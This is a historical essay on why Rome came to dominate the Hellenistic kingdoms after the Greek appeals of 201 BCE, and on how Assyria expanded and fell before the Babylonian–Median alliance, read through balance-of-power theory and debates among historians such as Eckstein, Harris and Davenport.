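Unlike Qin, which had fought its neighbours for centuries before conquering them, Rome came to the Greek kingdoms of the eastern Mediterranean from outside. It intervened on a large scale only after several Greek states asked it in 201 BCE for protection from two nearby kings. By 188 Rome had defeated both, and no state in the region could match it. By 30 it had annexed Macedon, Egypt and what remained of the Seleucid kingdom.

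### Three kingdoms and a republic

After Alexander the Great died in 323, his generals fought over his empire, and by about 280 three of their families held most of it. The Antigonids ruled Macedon and dominated much of Greece. The Seleucids ruled Syria and lands from Asia Minor to Iran. The Ptolemies ruled Egypt and also held southern Syria, Cyprus and many ports around the Aegean. Historians call these the Hellenistic kingdoms, after the Greek culture of their courts. The smaller states around them included the kingdom of Pergamum in western Asia Minor, the island republic of Rhodes, Athens, and two federations of Greek cities, the Achaean and Aetolian leagues.

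The balance among the three kingdoms was violent. *Rome Enters the Greek East* (Eckstein 2008), a history that applies realist theory to Rome's expansion, finds only four years between 323 and 160 in which none of the great monarchies was at war. Twelve of the first fourteen Seleucid kings died in battle or on campaign. But none of the three dynasties managed to destroy another. When the Seleucid king Antiochus III tried to take southern Syria, Ptolemy IV beat him at Raphia in 217, in a battle of about 150,000 men.

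Rome was busy in the western Mediterranean, where it won its first war with Carthage, the leading naval power there, in 241 and took Sicily. It seized Sardinia a few years later, and it controlled most of Italy through alliances. In 229 and 219 it sent expeditions across the Adriatic against Illyrian pirates. Some historians believe that Rome then signed formal treaties along the Illyrian coast to create a base for advancing into Greece. Eckstein thinks it gained only a few informal friends there, in minor places that high mountains cut off from the rest of the Greek world.

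### Agelaus's warning and Hannibal's treaty

The main source for the Greek side is *The Histories* of Polybius (Loeb edition, 1923), an Achaean politician who wrote around 150 BCE. He dated the first real contact between Greek and Italian affairs to a peace conference in 217, a year after Hannibal of Carthage invaded Italy.

Philip V of Macedon, then at war with the Aetolians, was watching the Nemean games when a courier brought news that Hannibal had destroyed a Roman army. Philip showed the letter only to Demetrius of Pharos, an Illyrian ruler whom the Romans had driven out. Demetrius urged him to end the war in Greece and invade Italy as a first step toward ruling the world.

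At the conference that followed, sixteen years before the Greek appeals to Rome, an Aetolian named Agelaus warned the delegates that whichever side won in the west would not be content with Italy and Sicily. He asked the Greeks to unite, and Philip to look after them as he would his own body, before the "clouds that loom in the west" settled on Greece. Some historians suspect that Polybius, who knew what happened later, put his own thoughts into the speech. In Polybius's version, Agelaus also told Philip to watch Italy for a chance to compete for world rule, so his advice was not purely defensive.

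The delegates made peace, and the Aetolians elected Agelaus as their general. They soon complained that he had cut off their income from plunder. In 212 or 211, despite Agelaus's earlier warning about the west, they allied with Rome against Philip and became its main partner in Greece.

Philip built a hundred galleys to carry troops across the Adriatic. He sailed for Illyria in 216 but fled in panic when he heard that Roman ships were approaching, though there were only ten. Polybius thought Philip could have taken Illyria if he had stayed, because Rome was busy fighting Hannibal.

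After Hannibal's victory at Cannae in 216 BCE, Philip V of Macedon made a treaty with him. Polybius preserves the text. Philip would help Carthage against Rome, and any peace Carthage made with Rome would cover him too. Rome would have to promise never to make war on him and to give up its friends on the Illyrian coast. If Rome attacked Philip or Carthage again, the other would help defend against it. That clause suggests that Hannibal and Philip expected Rome to survive the war and planned to confine it rather than absorb it.

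The alliance of Carthage and Macedon against Rome was external balancing in effect, but Philip's motive is less clear. Eckstein argues in a later article, *The Diplomacy of Intervention in the Middle Republic* (2009), that Philip attacked because he believed Rome had already lost. If so, he was bandwagoning with Carthage for a share of the gains. Either way, he did little for Hannibal. Rome found enough allies in Greece, including the Aetolians, Sparta and Pergamum, to keep him occupied, and the two sides made a compromise peace in 205. The alliance's main effect was to show the Roman Senate that an eastern king might join an enemy in the west.

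### Egypt falters

Eckstein's argument begins with Egypt's internal collapse. To fight Antiochus at Raphia, Ptolemy IV had armed native Egyptians as well as his Greek troops. This internal balancing won him the battle, but according to Polybius, the victory made the Egyptian soldiers too proud to obey orders, and they looked for a leader of their own. From about 207, a huge rebellion deprived the dynasty of much of the countryside and its revenue. Ptolemy IV then died and left the throne to a five-year-old, while ministers in Alexandria replaced one another through coups and riots.

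Political scientists speak of a power-transition crisis when one of the main powers in a system falters and the others hurry to profit from its weakness, or to stop their rivals from doing so. In the winter of 203–202, Philip and Antiochus agreed to divide the Ptolemaic possessions, although ancient writers differ about who was to get what. Philip attacked around the Aegean and Antiochus in southern Syria, where he defeated a Ptolemaic army at Panium in 200.

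A system with three great powers can balance if the two weaker ones combine against the strongest. Instead, the two stronger kings, Antiochus and Philip, combined against Egypt, and no third great power was left in the Greek world to oppose them. Eckstein estimates that with Egypt's resources added to his own, Antiochus might have commanded three times the military resources of Hannibal and Carthage, while Philip with Egypt might have commanded twice as much as they did.

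The smaller states did balance. Pergamum and Rhodes had been bitter rivals, but they allied against Philip. Athens abolished two of its citizen tribes because their names honoured Macedonian kings, which was a serious insult. It also asked Egypt for military help, but its government could give only vague answers while Antiochus's army was advancing. In autumn 201, envoys from Rhodes, Pergamum, Athens and Egypt itself arrived in Rome.

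Three of these four states had recently been on poor terms with Rome. Between 209 and 206, Egypt, Rhodes and Athens had tried to arrange a peace between Philip and the Aetolians, which would have freed Philip to turn on Rome. In 207 a Rhodian envoy had publicly denounced Rome's conduct. Eckstein thinks the four governments knew they might have to accept Roman patronage or even hegemony in return for help. They preferred that to Philip or Antiochus, partly because Rome was across the Adriatic. In notes on Eckstein's earlier book *Mediterranean Anarchy* (2006), the blogger ahorbinski quotes him calling Rome "the least threatening great power" available and the result "empire by invitation".

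The Greek states behaved much as theorists expect. Those nearest to the danger resisted first, and when their own strength ran out they turned to Rome for help. But Rome was stronger than the nearer threat and more dangerous in the long run, which the Greeks missed because they judged it by the little it had done in the Aegean so far. Rome had just spent two long wars learning to send armies overseas, and its victory over Carthage had removed the only western power that could have held it back.

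### The vote for war

Rome was not certain to agree. The Senate, a body of about 300 former officials who managed foreign affairs, included few men who knew the Greek world. Senators still needed a basic lesson in Greek geography in the winter of 198–197, the third year of the war. Eckstein borrows from the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow the idea of a catalyst, which is news that suddenly makes doing nothing look riskier than acting.

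The senators who heard the envoys' news had just lived through Hannibal's invasion. He had come from Spain, which had also seemed very far away, and many Romans blamed themselves for not having stopped him there. The two kings had more than 150 large warships between them. Ancient states kept no permanent embassies abroad, so the senators could not check how strong the kings were or what they intended, and they planned for the worst case.

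Eckstein adds two motives that a modern reader might miss. Greeks and Romans generally admired a strong state that helped a wronged one, so intervention aroused less suspicion than it does now. Rome also owed a religious debt to King Attalus of Pergamum. According to a prophecy in 205, Hannibal would not leave Italy until the Romans brought a goddess, the Great Mother, from Asia Minor. Attalus helped them get her sacred stone, and Hannibal left in 203.

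The Senate proposed an ultimatum to Philip, with war to follow if he refused. The citizen assembly overwhelmingly rejected it. A tribune named Quintus Baebius accused the Senate of starting one war after another. The consul Sulpicius Galba then told a public meeting that Romans would have to fight Philip in either Macedonia or Italy. The assembly approved the war in a second vote, but it remained controversial. In autumn 200, after the war had begun, a relative of Baebius staged a comedy by Plautus with a scene that mocked Greek envoys for taking up places at a rich man's table while poor Romans went without.

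Eckstein concludes that the decision to intervene was "a near-run thing" and that Rome would have stayed out if the embassies had not come. He thinks Philip, Antiochus or both would then have come to dominate the east. Nobody can test this, but if he is right, the old balance was already finished by 201, and the Greek states could influence only who would dominate them.

### Doubts about the pact

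Much of this account depends on the agreement between the kings. David Magie, in 1939, and R. M. Errington, from the 1970s, argued that the Greek governments exaggerated or invented it. Those governments had good reason to, since Romans might ignore a quarrel in the Aegean but not a joint plan to overturn the whole Greek world. Erich Gruen suggested that the envoys asked only for Roman mediation. The part of Polybius's history that described the debate in Rome is lost, so nobody knows exactly what the envoys told the Senate.

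Eckstein replies that Polybius treated the pact as a fact and connected it to Rome's intervention. Two later writers, Appian and Justin, say that the Rhodian and Egyptian envoys warned the Senate. Eckstein also cites an inscription from Bargylia, in south-western Asia Minor, which Boris Dreyer discussed in 2003, and considers it decisive. Finally, he argues that Pergamum and Rhodes would not have put aside their rivalry, nor Athens have insulted Philip so openly, over an invented danger. That argument shows only that these states were frightened. The inscription and Polybius are better evidence, and the pact was probably real. Richard Evans (2009) also accepts it, in a review that criticizes much else in *Rome Enters the Greek East*.

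Evans is less convinced that Egypt was close to destruction. It fielded 60,000 men at Panium, a large army for a collapsing state, and the dynasty survived its defeat there. In 196 Antiochus set out by sea after hearing that Ptolemy V was dead, but turned back in Lycia, on the south coast of Asia Minor, when he learned that the report was false. Evans takes this as a sign that Antiochus knew he could not take Egypt easily. Eckstein credits Roman pressure with saving Egypt, but Evans objects that this is hard to reconcile with Eckstein's claim that Rome had little influence in the east.

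Whether Egypt was close to collapse matters for the argument about balancing. If it was, the smaller states turned to Rome because nothing else could save them, but if it wasn't, they gave up their independence to escape a danger that the old system might have survived. They could not have known whether Egypt would hold out, and waiting to find out would have been risky.

### Roman aggression

William Harris raised a different objection in *War and Imperialism in Republican Rome* (1979). He argued that the republic depended on constant war and that the Greek embassies merely gave the Romans a convenient excuse. Aristocrats needed victories to gain wealth and standing, poorer citizens wanted plunder and land, and the alliances that held Italy together existed for fighting. Men had to serve in ten campaigns before they could stand for even the lowest public office, and between 230 and 188 about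 13 percent of Roman men were in the army in an average year.

Eckstein accepts that Rome was warlike but replies that its rivals were too. The Achaean League and kings such as Philip, Antiochus and Attalus also went to war almost every year, and a Hellenistic king proved his right to rule by winning battles. Polybius had seen both Romans and Macedonians fight, and he described the Macedonians as the ones who enjoyed war as if it were a banquet. If all the competitors were aggressive, aggression cannot explain why one of them beat the rest.

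This reasoning holds for why Rome won, but not for why it went to war, since a habit that every state shares can still cause each state's wars. Eckstein himself lists Roman militarism among the causes of the decision to go to war in 200 BCE.

His better evidence comes from that year, when men who merely wanted an excuse for plunder would have had easier options than a war in Greece. A consul could have sought glory in northern Italy, where Celtic tribes had just killed 7,000 Romans and were about to destroy the colony of Placentia. The war in the east was also expensive for the people who proposed it. The Roman treasury had been about to start repaying wartime loans, and most of the lenders were senators. They put off their own repayment to fight Philip, and were still complaining about the money in 196.

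Harris's supporters can answer that a reluctant government would not have gone back to the assembly after an overwhelming refusal, as the Senate did. They can also question the sources. Livy, in *The History of Rome*, written two centuries after the event, says that Athenian pleas moved the Romans to renew the war. He also says that Philip sent men and money to Hannibal in Africa, which Eckstein dismisses as propaganda. Livy wrote the words of Galba's speech himself, and Harris thinks he invented all of it. Eckstein says that its message was simple enough for people to remember, but Livy could also have guessed a message that simple.

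Evans adds that wealthier citizens dominated the assembly that refused the war, so their motive may have been money rather than exhaustion. Even so, the refusal makes it hard to believe that the whole society was eager for conquest in 200 BCE.

According to a 2013 survey of the book's reception in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review*, Christopher Smith and Liv Yarrow complained that Eckstein presents realism as a single school and deals too briefly with its critics. Paul Burton, a former student of Eckstein's, defended him, but also thinks the Romans reached their position by building friendships as well as through violence. The case of Pergamum supports Burton's view, since it had been a useful friend to Rome before it asked for anything.

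Eckstein has the stronger case on the decision of 201–200. His book stops around 170, however, and fear is a less plausible motive for what Rome did later, when no state in the Mediterranean could threaten it. Harris's account fits those decades better, though not perfectly. In 167 the elder Cato helped talk the Senate out of a war with Rhodes, arguing that the Rhodians had not injured Rome enough to deserve one.

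### From hegemony to annexation

Galba's campaign against Philip failed, and his soldiers later mutinied. Titus Quinctius Flamininus took over the war and defeated Philip at Cynoscephalae in 197. Livy summarized the settlement as the Romans granting peace to Philip and liberty to Greece. Philip kept Macedon but lost control of the Greek cities. Rome withdrew its army two years after proclaiming the cities free.

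The Aetolians had fought on the Roman side and felt cheated of their reward. In 192 they invited Antiochus to Greece. He found few other allies there, and the Romans drove him out, followed him into Asia Minor, and defeated him at Magnesia. Under the peace of Apamea in 188, Antiochus had to give up all his territory west of the Taurus mountains, according to Polybius's outline of his history. He also surrendered most of his fleet and paid a very large indemnity. Rome kept none of the land and gave most of it to Pergamum and Rhodes, the states that had asked for help in 201.

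Greek states governed themselves and quarrelled with one another, but they had to consider what Rome would allow. This was hegemony on Watson's scale. Eckstein dates the end of the old multipolar system to 188 BCE, because after that Rome was the only great power in the region.

Rome then tightened its control. In 168 the Romans defeated Philip's son Perseus at Pydna, abolished the Macedonian monarchy, and divided the country into four republics. In the same year Antiochus IV, a son of Antiochus III, was about to take Alexandria when a Roman envoy handed him an order to leave Egypt. The envoy drew a circle around him in the sand and told him to answer before stepping out of it. Antiochus took his army home, so Rome saved Egypt without sending legions like those the Greek states had hoped for in 201.

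As Evans points out, formal Roman rule across the Adriatic began only in the 140s, after two generations of military intervention. Rome made Macedonia a province after a revolt that decade. In 146 it defeated the Achaean League and destroyed Corinth, a few months after destroying Carthage. The last king of Pergamum left his kingdom to Rome in his will in 133. Pompey abolished what was left of the Seleucid kingdom in the 60s, and Octavian, the future emperor Augustus, annexed Egypt in 30 after defeating Cleopatra and Mark Antony.

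According to Evans, Rome delayed annexation because the Romans of this period did not often annex the lands of friends and allies, and they had not conquered mainland Greece before 146. Whatever the reason, the delay made resistance harder to organize. Each war seemed to concern one king or one league, and most of the settlements left some Greek states better off. By the time Rome began turning allies into subjects, it had broken every army that could have led a coalition.

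### Why Macedon and the Seleucids did not combine

Rome fought Macedon from 200 to 197 BCE, the Seleucid king Antiochus III from 192 to 188, and Macedon again from 171 to 168. In each war, whichever of the two kingdoms Rome was not fighting stood aside or helped Rome.

Philip and Antiochus had agreed in 203–202 to share Egypt's possessions, but the pact gave neither king much reason to rescue the other. While Philip fought the Romans, Antiochus finished conquering southern Syria and then moved along the coast of Asia Minor. In 196 he crossed into Thrace, which Philip had been trying to control, so Philip's defeat was convenient for him. The Romans warned Antiochus away from Egypt but otherwise avoided a war with him until they had dealt with Philip.

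When Rome went to war with Antiochus III, Philip V helped the Romans. Antiochus had alienated this possible ally by supporting another claimant to the Macedonian throne. Rome let Philip keep towns he captured, returned his hostage son, and cancelled the rest of his indemnity. In return, he supplied the Roman army and prepared the roads for its march to Asia. While Rome was destroying Macedon between 171 and 168, Antiochus IV was fighting Egypt over southern Syria, which his father had fought for at Raphia.

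Qin had used bribes and separate deals to keep its enemies divided. Rome made separate deals too, but Macedon and the Seleucids needed little encouragement to stay divided, because they had been rivals for a century. According to Ahorbinski's notes, Eckstein judged that Philip and Antiochus took too narrow a view in the crisis after 203. But each king had reasons at the time for leaving the other to fight Rome alone, an ordinary case of buck-passing. His rival was close and familiar, and the land that rival might lose was worth having.

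A joint war against Rome might not have saved the Hellenistic kingdoms. Evans doubts that Antiochus was as good a commander as Hannibal, or even Philip. More importantly, Hannibal had won several great battles against Rome and still lost the war.

### Citizens and allies

When a Celtic army invaded central Italy in 225, the Romans collected lists of all the men in Italy whom they could call on. Polybius gives the numbers, and these are the main groups on the rolls:

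| People | Infantry | Cavalry |
|---|---|---|
| Romans and Campanians | 250,000 | 23,000 |
| Latins | 80,000 | 5,000 |
| Samnites | 70,000 | 7,000 |
| Iapygians and Messapians | 50,000 | 16,000 |
| Lucanians | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| Marsi, Marrucini, Frentani and Vestini | 20,000 | 4,000 |

Polybius puts the total number of Romans and allies able to bear arms, including troops already in service and some smaller peoples, at more than 700,000 infantry and 70,000 cavalry. He notes that Hannibal invaded Italy with fewer than 20,000 men.

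These were men fit to serve, and Rome could never have fed or armed them all at once. The figure for citizens is plausible because Livy's census total from about the same time is roughly 270,000, although the two numbers may come from the same official registers, in which case they are not independent evidence.

The totals also show Rome's losses in the war against Hannibal. Livy's census figure falls to 137,000 in 209 and recovers to 219,000 by the end of the war. Eckstein says Rome lost a third of the citizens available for service, though the figure of 219,000 implies a loss of about a fifth. Not all of the missing men were dead, since Capua, the chief Campanian city, had gone over to Hannibal. Even so, Rome kept raising new armies and was fighting in Greece within two years of defeating Carthage.

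It could do this because of how it treated the Italians it had conquered. Rome gave some communities full citizenship and others partial citizenship. Most of the rest became allies, which kept their own governments and owed Rome soldiers rather than tribute. Those soldiers fought beside the Roman legions and received a share of the plunder. A people that Rome defeated in one war therefore supplied troops for the next, which made conquest in Italy highly cumulative in the sense used earlier. Rome had nothing like Qin's county officials, so the allies' own magistrates found and equipped the recruits.

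This arrangement was vulnerable to disloyalty, and Hannibal's strategy depended on getting Rome's allies to defect. After Cannae, much of southern Italy deserted Rome, but the Latins and most of central Italy stayed loyal, and some southern towns held out despite great suffering. According to Polybius, the people of Petelia endured an eleven-month siege. They ate all the leather in the city and the bark of its trees before surrendering with Rome's permission.

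The Hellenistic kings had no reserve of soldiers like Rome's. They relied on professional soldiers and military settlers, who took years to replace, so one great defeat was enough to end each war. Philip made peace after Cynoscephalae, Antiochus III made peace after Magnesia, and Perseus lost his kingdom at Pydna. Roman armies suffered about 90 major defeats during the republic. Eckstein cites this number to show how dangerous Rome's world was, but it also shows that Rome could survive many defeats.

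Because Rome had so much manpower, beating it in a battle would probably not have been enough to defeat it. Manpower does not explain why the Romans won those three battles, since they did not have overwhelming numbers in them. The Greek embassies gave Rome a reason to come east, but the Italians did most of the fighting. Evans objects that Eckstein overstates how much Rome depended on its Greek allies, who supplied few troops compared with the forces Rome raised in Italy.

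### The constitution

Polybius thought the deeper explanation was political. He broke off his narrative at Cannae, the worst moment of the war, to describe the Roman constitution, because he believed it had allowed Rome to recover. Consuls commanded the armies, the Senate controlled money and foreign policy, and the people elected officials and voted on war and peace. Each could obstruct the others, so each needed the others' cooperation.

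Machiavelli argued in the sixteenth century that a republic could keep peace at home by leaving its common people unarmed, as Venice did, or by keeping foreigners out, as Sparta did. Either choice kept its army small. Rome armed its poor and admitted outsiders, which gave it large armies but constant quarrels at home. He thought Rome's choice was better, because a small republic may be unable to avoid war.

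The political scientist Daniel Deudney (2007) applies this tradition to balance-of-power theory in *'A Republic for Expansion'*. His argument addresses a gap in Eckstein's realism, which offers no way to predict which state will win if every state in a harsh system becomes equally militaristic. Rome differed from the kingdoms in its institutions. A Hellenistic king had subjects and paid soldiers, while Rome had citizens who voted on its wars and could hope for a share in the results. As the vote of 200 BCE shows, the assembly could delay a war it thought unnecessary, but once it had agreed, the state could ask a great deal of people who had already suffered heavy losses.

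Rome's willingness to extend citizenship and alliance to the people it defeated probably mattered more than its mixed constitution. Polybius considered Carthage's constitution mixed too, and Carthage lost, so dividing power was not enough by itself. But Rome refused full citizenship to most of its Italian allies until they revolted in 91 BCE, and then granted it under the pressure of war.

The republic did not survive its conquests. Long wars overseas produced armies more loyal to their commanders than to the Senate, and the commanders used them against one another. Octavian annexed Egypt as the winner of a civil war, and no assembly could have refused him. Deudney notes that the founders of the United States studied the collapse of the Roman constitution as a problem they had to solve. The empire lasted for centuries more, longer than any except China's, according to *The Long-Term Evolution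 of Roman Power*, a later work by Harris. But no state ever reunited Europe after Rome fell, the way the Han and later dynasties reunited China.

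## Assyria, Babylon and Persia, 900–525 BCE

Unlike the state systems that Qin and Rome conquered, the one in the Near East briefly returned. Assyria, a kingdom on the upper Tigris in what is now northern Iraq, dominated most of the region by the 660s. In 612 an alliance of Babylonians and Medes destroyed Nineveh, its capital, and four large kingdoms took over its former territory and the lands around it. Persia had conquered all four by 525.

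In 900 BCE Assyria was only one of several powers. Babylonia, to the south, had older cities and great religious prestige, but the Chaldean and Aramaean tribes living there often acted independently of its kings. Elam lay further east, in south-western Iran. Urartu was forming around Lake Van, in the mountains north of Assyria. Egypt was still united under a dynasty of Libyan descent, though it later split among rival rulers. Between Egypt and Assyria lay the small kingdoms of Syria and Palestine, including Damascus, Hamath, Israel and Judah. According to Wilkinson's *The Power Configuration Sequence of the Central World System, 1500–700 BC*, no state had yet brought the whole region under one rule.

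### The coalition at Qarqar

By the 850s the Assyrian king Shalmaneser III was leading his army west across the Euphrates. In 853, at Qarqar in the kingdom of Hamath, he met a coalition that he said had twelve kings, although his inscription lists only eleven contingents. *Situation and Organisation* (Davenport 2016), a study of how Assyria built its empire, translates the list. Damascus sent 20,000 soldiers, 1,200 chariots and 1,200 cavalry. Hamath sent 10,000 soldiers. Ahab of Israel sent 10,000 soldiers and 2,000 chariots, though some historians suspect the chariot figure is a slip for 200. Egypt sent 1,000 men, the port of Arvad 200, and an Arab leader 1,000 camels.

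Davenport doubts that any one state commanded this army, and thinks each ruler contributed according to how much danger he saw. The king of Hamath sent so many men because Shalmaneser was already burning towns there. Egypt was far away and sent few. Balance-of-power theorists predict this pattern, in which the states nearest the threat contribute the most.

Shalmaneser claimed a crushing victory at Qarqar. But he campaigned elsewhere for the next few years, and the coalition fought him each time he came back, in 849, 848 and 845. Many scholars therefore suspect that the battle was a setback for him, or even a defeat.

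The coalition broke up while Assyria was still dangerous. Hazael replaced Ben-Hadad as king of Damascus. When Shalmaneser attacked the city in 841, none of the old allies came to help, and Jehu, who had just seized the throne of Israel, paid tribute to Assyria instead. The alliance had lasted at least eight years, longer than any of the coalitions against Qin, but it seems to have depended on the kings who made it.

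### The victors' records

The troop list comes from Shalmaneser himself, and an Assyrian king had every reason to exaggerate the size of an army he claimed to have beaten. Until scholars learned to read cuneiform in the nineteenth century, they knew Assyria mainly from the writings of its victims. *Approaching the early Neo-Assyrian period*, a chapter in a 2025 history of the kingdom, shows that the kings' own inscriptions then gave them the opposite bias.

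The kings probably wrote these texts for the gods and for future rulers, and they hid defeats or left them out. The Eponym Chronicle, which briefly lists the main target of each year's campaign, is a useful check. If a king claims to have destroyed an enemy but has to fight him again later, the claim is probably false.

The inscriptions also make it hard to know why other states fought. Assyrian kings believed they had a right to rule everyone, so they treated any alliance that got in their way as a revolt. In 805, for example, Adad-nirari III fought the king of Arpad, in northern Syria, and eight other kings, whom he accused of rebellion in his royal inscriptions. But a boundary stone from the same war shows that he had come to help a small ally, Kummuh, in a border dispute with its neighbour Gurgum.

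Around the same time, sixteen kings besieged a city belonging to Zakkur of Hamath. The surviving part of Zakkur's inscription doesn't mention Assyria, though historians have often assumed that the kings wanted to force him into an alliance against it. Davenport thinks Zakkur's neighbours may have attacked because he had taken over another kingdom.

Davenport argues that the coalition at Qarqar was the only one of the ninth and eighth centuries clearly directed against Assyria, and that even the alliance that defended Arpad in 743 was local. If so, balancing in the strict sense was rarer than the older histories suggest. Whatever their reasons, Arpad's defenders were still fighting the strongest state in the region, but allies who come to save one city have no reason to stay together once it falls.

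### From vassals to provinces

Assyria weakened in the early eighth century. Its cities and provinces revolted, plague broke out at least twice, and the army campaigned less often. Tiglath-pileser III became king in 745, after a revolt in the city of Kalhu. Within two decades he had conquered much of Syria and Palestine and made himself king of Babylon.

Historians usually credit Assyria's expansion to three changes under Tiglath-pileser. He turned many vassal kingdoms into provinces, relied more on full-time soldiers, and moved conquered people around the empire on a large scale. Each change made conquests more useful to Assyria.

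A vassal king kept his throne, his army and most of his revenue, and paid tribute in return. Earlier Assyrian kings could enforce this only by returning with an army. They usually sent one large army in one direction each year, so a vassal on the other side of the empire could stop paying, repair his walls, and expect to be left alone until the next spring. A province had a governor instead of a king, who collected taxes and grain, raised troops, and could keep a garrison there all year. The next campaign could then start from the province, hundreds of kilometres closer to its target.

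Full-time soldiers could fight during the harvest and stay in distant garrisons, which farmers called up for a season could not easily do. Deportation separated people from their local leaders and brought labour and skills to places where the king wanted them. Families usually moved together, and some did well in their new homes. Sargon II, who ruled from 722 to 705, claimed to have deported more than 27,000 people from Samaria, the capital of Israel, and to have formed a unit of his own army from Israel's chariots and their crews. One of his inscriptions gives 50 chariots and another gives 200.

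Assyria had independently developed something like Qin's county system. On Watson's scale, it was moving its western neighbours from hegemony to empire.

Historians dispute how much of this was new. Emil Forrer argued in 1920 that Tiglath-pileser had overhauled the provincial system, but later research has undermined much of his case. Davenport shows that Ashurnasirpal II was already appointing tax collectors in conquered territory in the ninth century, and storing the grain of 250 captured towns in a single provincial capital. Nicholas Postgate found that a larger reorganization took place under Adad-nirari III, two generations before Tiglath-pileser. The Assyrians named each year after an official, often a governor, and these names are further evidence of change before Tiglath-pileser. They include the governors of 11 provinces between 850 and 800, and of 20 between 800 and 750, though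 several of the later provinces were created by dividing older ones.

Mario Liverani, however, has argued that the early provinces were little more than Assyrian outposts, whose governors controlled the town and not much beyond it. The army did not change suddenly either, since earlier kings had already combined professional soldiers with provincial levies. Palmisano, in *Empire Strikes Back*, goes further, treating Assyrian institutions from about 1350 BCE onward as continuous. Tiglath-pileser also left many vassals in place.

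Davenport argues that the provinces changed more in location than in design. Before 745 nearly all of them lay east of the Euphrates, and Assyrian authority weakened with distance. Tiglath-pileser found a way to keep troops permanently beyond the river, which reduced the loss of strength over distance that Boulding described. He was also lucky that his rivals Egypt, Urartu and Babylonia were all in decline.

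This explanation seems more convincing than one that credits a single great reformer. It also changes the lesson for balancing, because Assyria's neighbours had little warning that its provincial system was about to become much more dangerous. They had lived beside it for more than a century, and for most of that time it had not extended beyond the Euphrates.

### Who resisted and who did not

*Balancing and Balancing Failure in Biblical Times*, by Stuart Kaufman and William Wohlforth, is the study of this system in the collection on the balance of power. The table below sorts the main episodes roughly by who did and did not balance against Assyria, though the rulers' aims are often uncertain.

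| Years BCE | Who resisted Assyria | Who helped it or stood aside | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 853–845 | Damascus, Hamath, Israel and smaller allies | Babylonia's king was Shalmaneser's ally | Assyria made little progress in Syria |
| 743–729 | Urartu and Arpad, later Damascus and Israel | Judah paid Assyria for help; Egypt stayed out | Assyria annexed Arpad, Damascus and part of Israel, and took the Babylonian throne |
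| 721–689 | Babylonian rebels and Elam; Egypt and Judah | Elam refused to help Babylon in 710; several western kings submitted in 701 | Assyria kept its provinces and sacked Babylon |
| 674–663 | Egypt | Elam was at peace with Assyria until 664; western vassals supplied troops | Assyria conquered Egypt |
| 652–646 | Babylon and Elam | Egypt broke away but did not join them | Assyria retook Babylon and sacked the Elamite capital |

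Assyria always had enemies, but it rarely had to fight all the strong ones at once. It usually relied on one main army, so its rivals' most dangerous option would have been a simultaneous attack by Urartu, Elam and Egypt. Coordinating such an attack would have been very hard because they were at opposite ends of the region, with Assyria in the middle.

Local quarrels made it harder to unite against Assyria. In the 730s Damascus and Israel attacked Judah, perhaps to force it to join them against Assyria. According to the Bible, King Ahaz of Judah sent Tiglath-pileser silver and gold and asked for rescue. Tiglath-pileser then defeated both of Judah's enemies. He boasted that he had shut the king of Damascus in his city like a caged bird and destroyed 591 towns. Ahaz kept his throne as a vassal of Assyria, a much larger neighbour.

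### Elam and the Babylonian rebels

Elam was Assyria's most persistent opponent. If Assyria held Babylonia securely, its army would be on Elam's border, so Elam's kings had good reason to support anyone in Babylonia who would fight the Assyrians.

In 721, while Sargon was still securing the Assyrian throne, a Chaldean leader named Marduk-apla-iddina (the Merodach-baladan of the Bible) made himself king of Babylon. Elam's army fought Sargon's at Der the following year. Sargon and Marduk-apla-iddina both claimed victory, but according to the Babylonian Chronicle, a year-by-year record of events, the Elamites won and Marduk-apla-iddina arrived too late for the battle. The Chronicle is the most believable of the three accounts, since a Babylonian scribe had no obvious reason to invent his own king's late arrival. Sargon stayed out of Babylonia for the next ten years.

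When Sargon came back in 710, a different king ruled Elam. Marduk-apla-iddina sent this king expensive gifts to ask for help, but by Sargon's account the king refused, and Sargon took Babylon. Sargon's death in 705 set off new revolts, and Elamite troops again fought beside the rebels. In 694 Elam captured the son whom Sargon's successor, Sennacherib, had made king of Babylon. Three years later the Babylonians emptied a temple treasury to hire an Elamite army, which fought Sennacherib at Halule. Sennacherib claimed to have killed 150,000 men there, but according to the Babylonian Chronicle the Assyrians retreated. Elam's king then had a stroke, and no help came before Babylon fell in 689.

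The last attempt began inside the Assyrian royal family. Ashurbanipal ruled Assyria while his brother Shamash-shum-ukin ruled Babylon under him. In 652 Shamash-shum-ukin revolted with support from Elam, but coups overthrew two Elamite kings during the war. Ashurbanipal starved Babylon into surrender in 648 and sacked Susa, the Elamite capital, soon afterward.

Elam had balanced against Assyria for more than seventy years by helping to keep Babylonia unsettled. Its help was unreliable because it depended on who was king of Elam and how safe he was at home. When Ashurbanipal crushed Elam, he removed a large state between Assyria and the peoples of the Iranian plateau.

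### The conquest of Egypt

Kings from Kush, in what is now Sudan, had meanwhile taken control of Egypt. They encouraged revolts in Palestine and sent an army there in 701, without much success. This kept the fighting away from Egypt for a while, but it convinced the Assyrians that they could not hold Palestine safely while Egypt was free to interfere.

Esarhaddon, Sennacherib's son, failed in his invasion of Egypt in 674 but captured Memphis in 671. The Kushite king returned as soon as the Assyrian army left, and Ashurbanipal had to send further expeditions, the last of which sacked Thebes in about 663.

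Assyria now dominated every major state in the region except Urartu and Elam, but its hold on Egypt was weak. It governed Egypt through local princes, and in the 650s one of them, Psamtik of Sais, drove out or outlasted the remaining Assyrian garrisons and reunited the country under his own rule. Ashurbanipal was soon busy with his brother's revolt and apparently never tried to win Egypt back. Assyria had controlled both Egypt and Babylonia for less than twenty years. Gilpin's limit on expansion had begun to constrain Assyria, which the coalitions had failed to do.

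### The fall of Nineveh

Oates (2008), in *The fall of Assyria (635–609 B.C.)*, notes that Ashburbanipal's reign is among the best documented in Assyrian history, yet almost nothing is known of its final years. After his death, rivals fought over the throne. Nabopolassar became king in Babylon in 626 and took about ten years to drive the Assyrians out of Babylonia.

Nabopolassar of Babylon could not finish the war against Assyria alone. In 615 he attacked Ashur, the old religious capital, but had to retreat. The next year the Medes, a people of the Zagros mountains to the east, took the city under their king Cyaxares. Nabopolassar arrived after the fighting was over, and the two kings made an alliance beside the ruins. In 612 they besieged Nineveh together, and it fell after three months. An Assyrian prince held out at Harran, further west, until 609.

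The alliance between Babylon and the Medes came late, after Assyria had lost Babylonia and fought a civil war. It also attacked the Assyrian homeland from two sides, which earlier enemies had not managed. There were only two main partners, so neither could expect the other to win the war for it.

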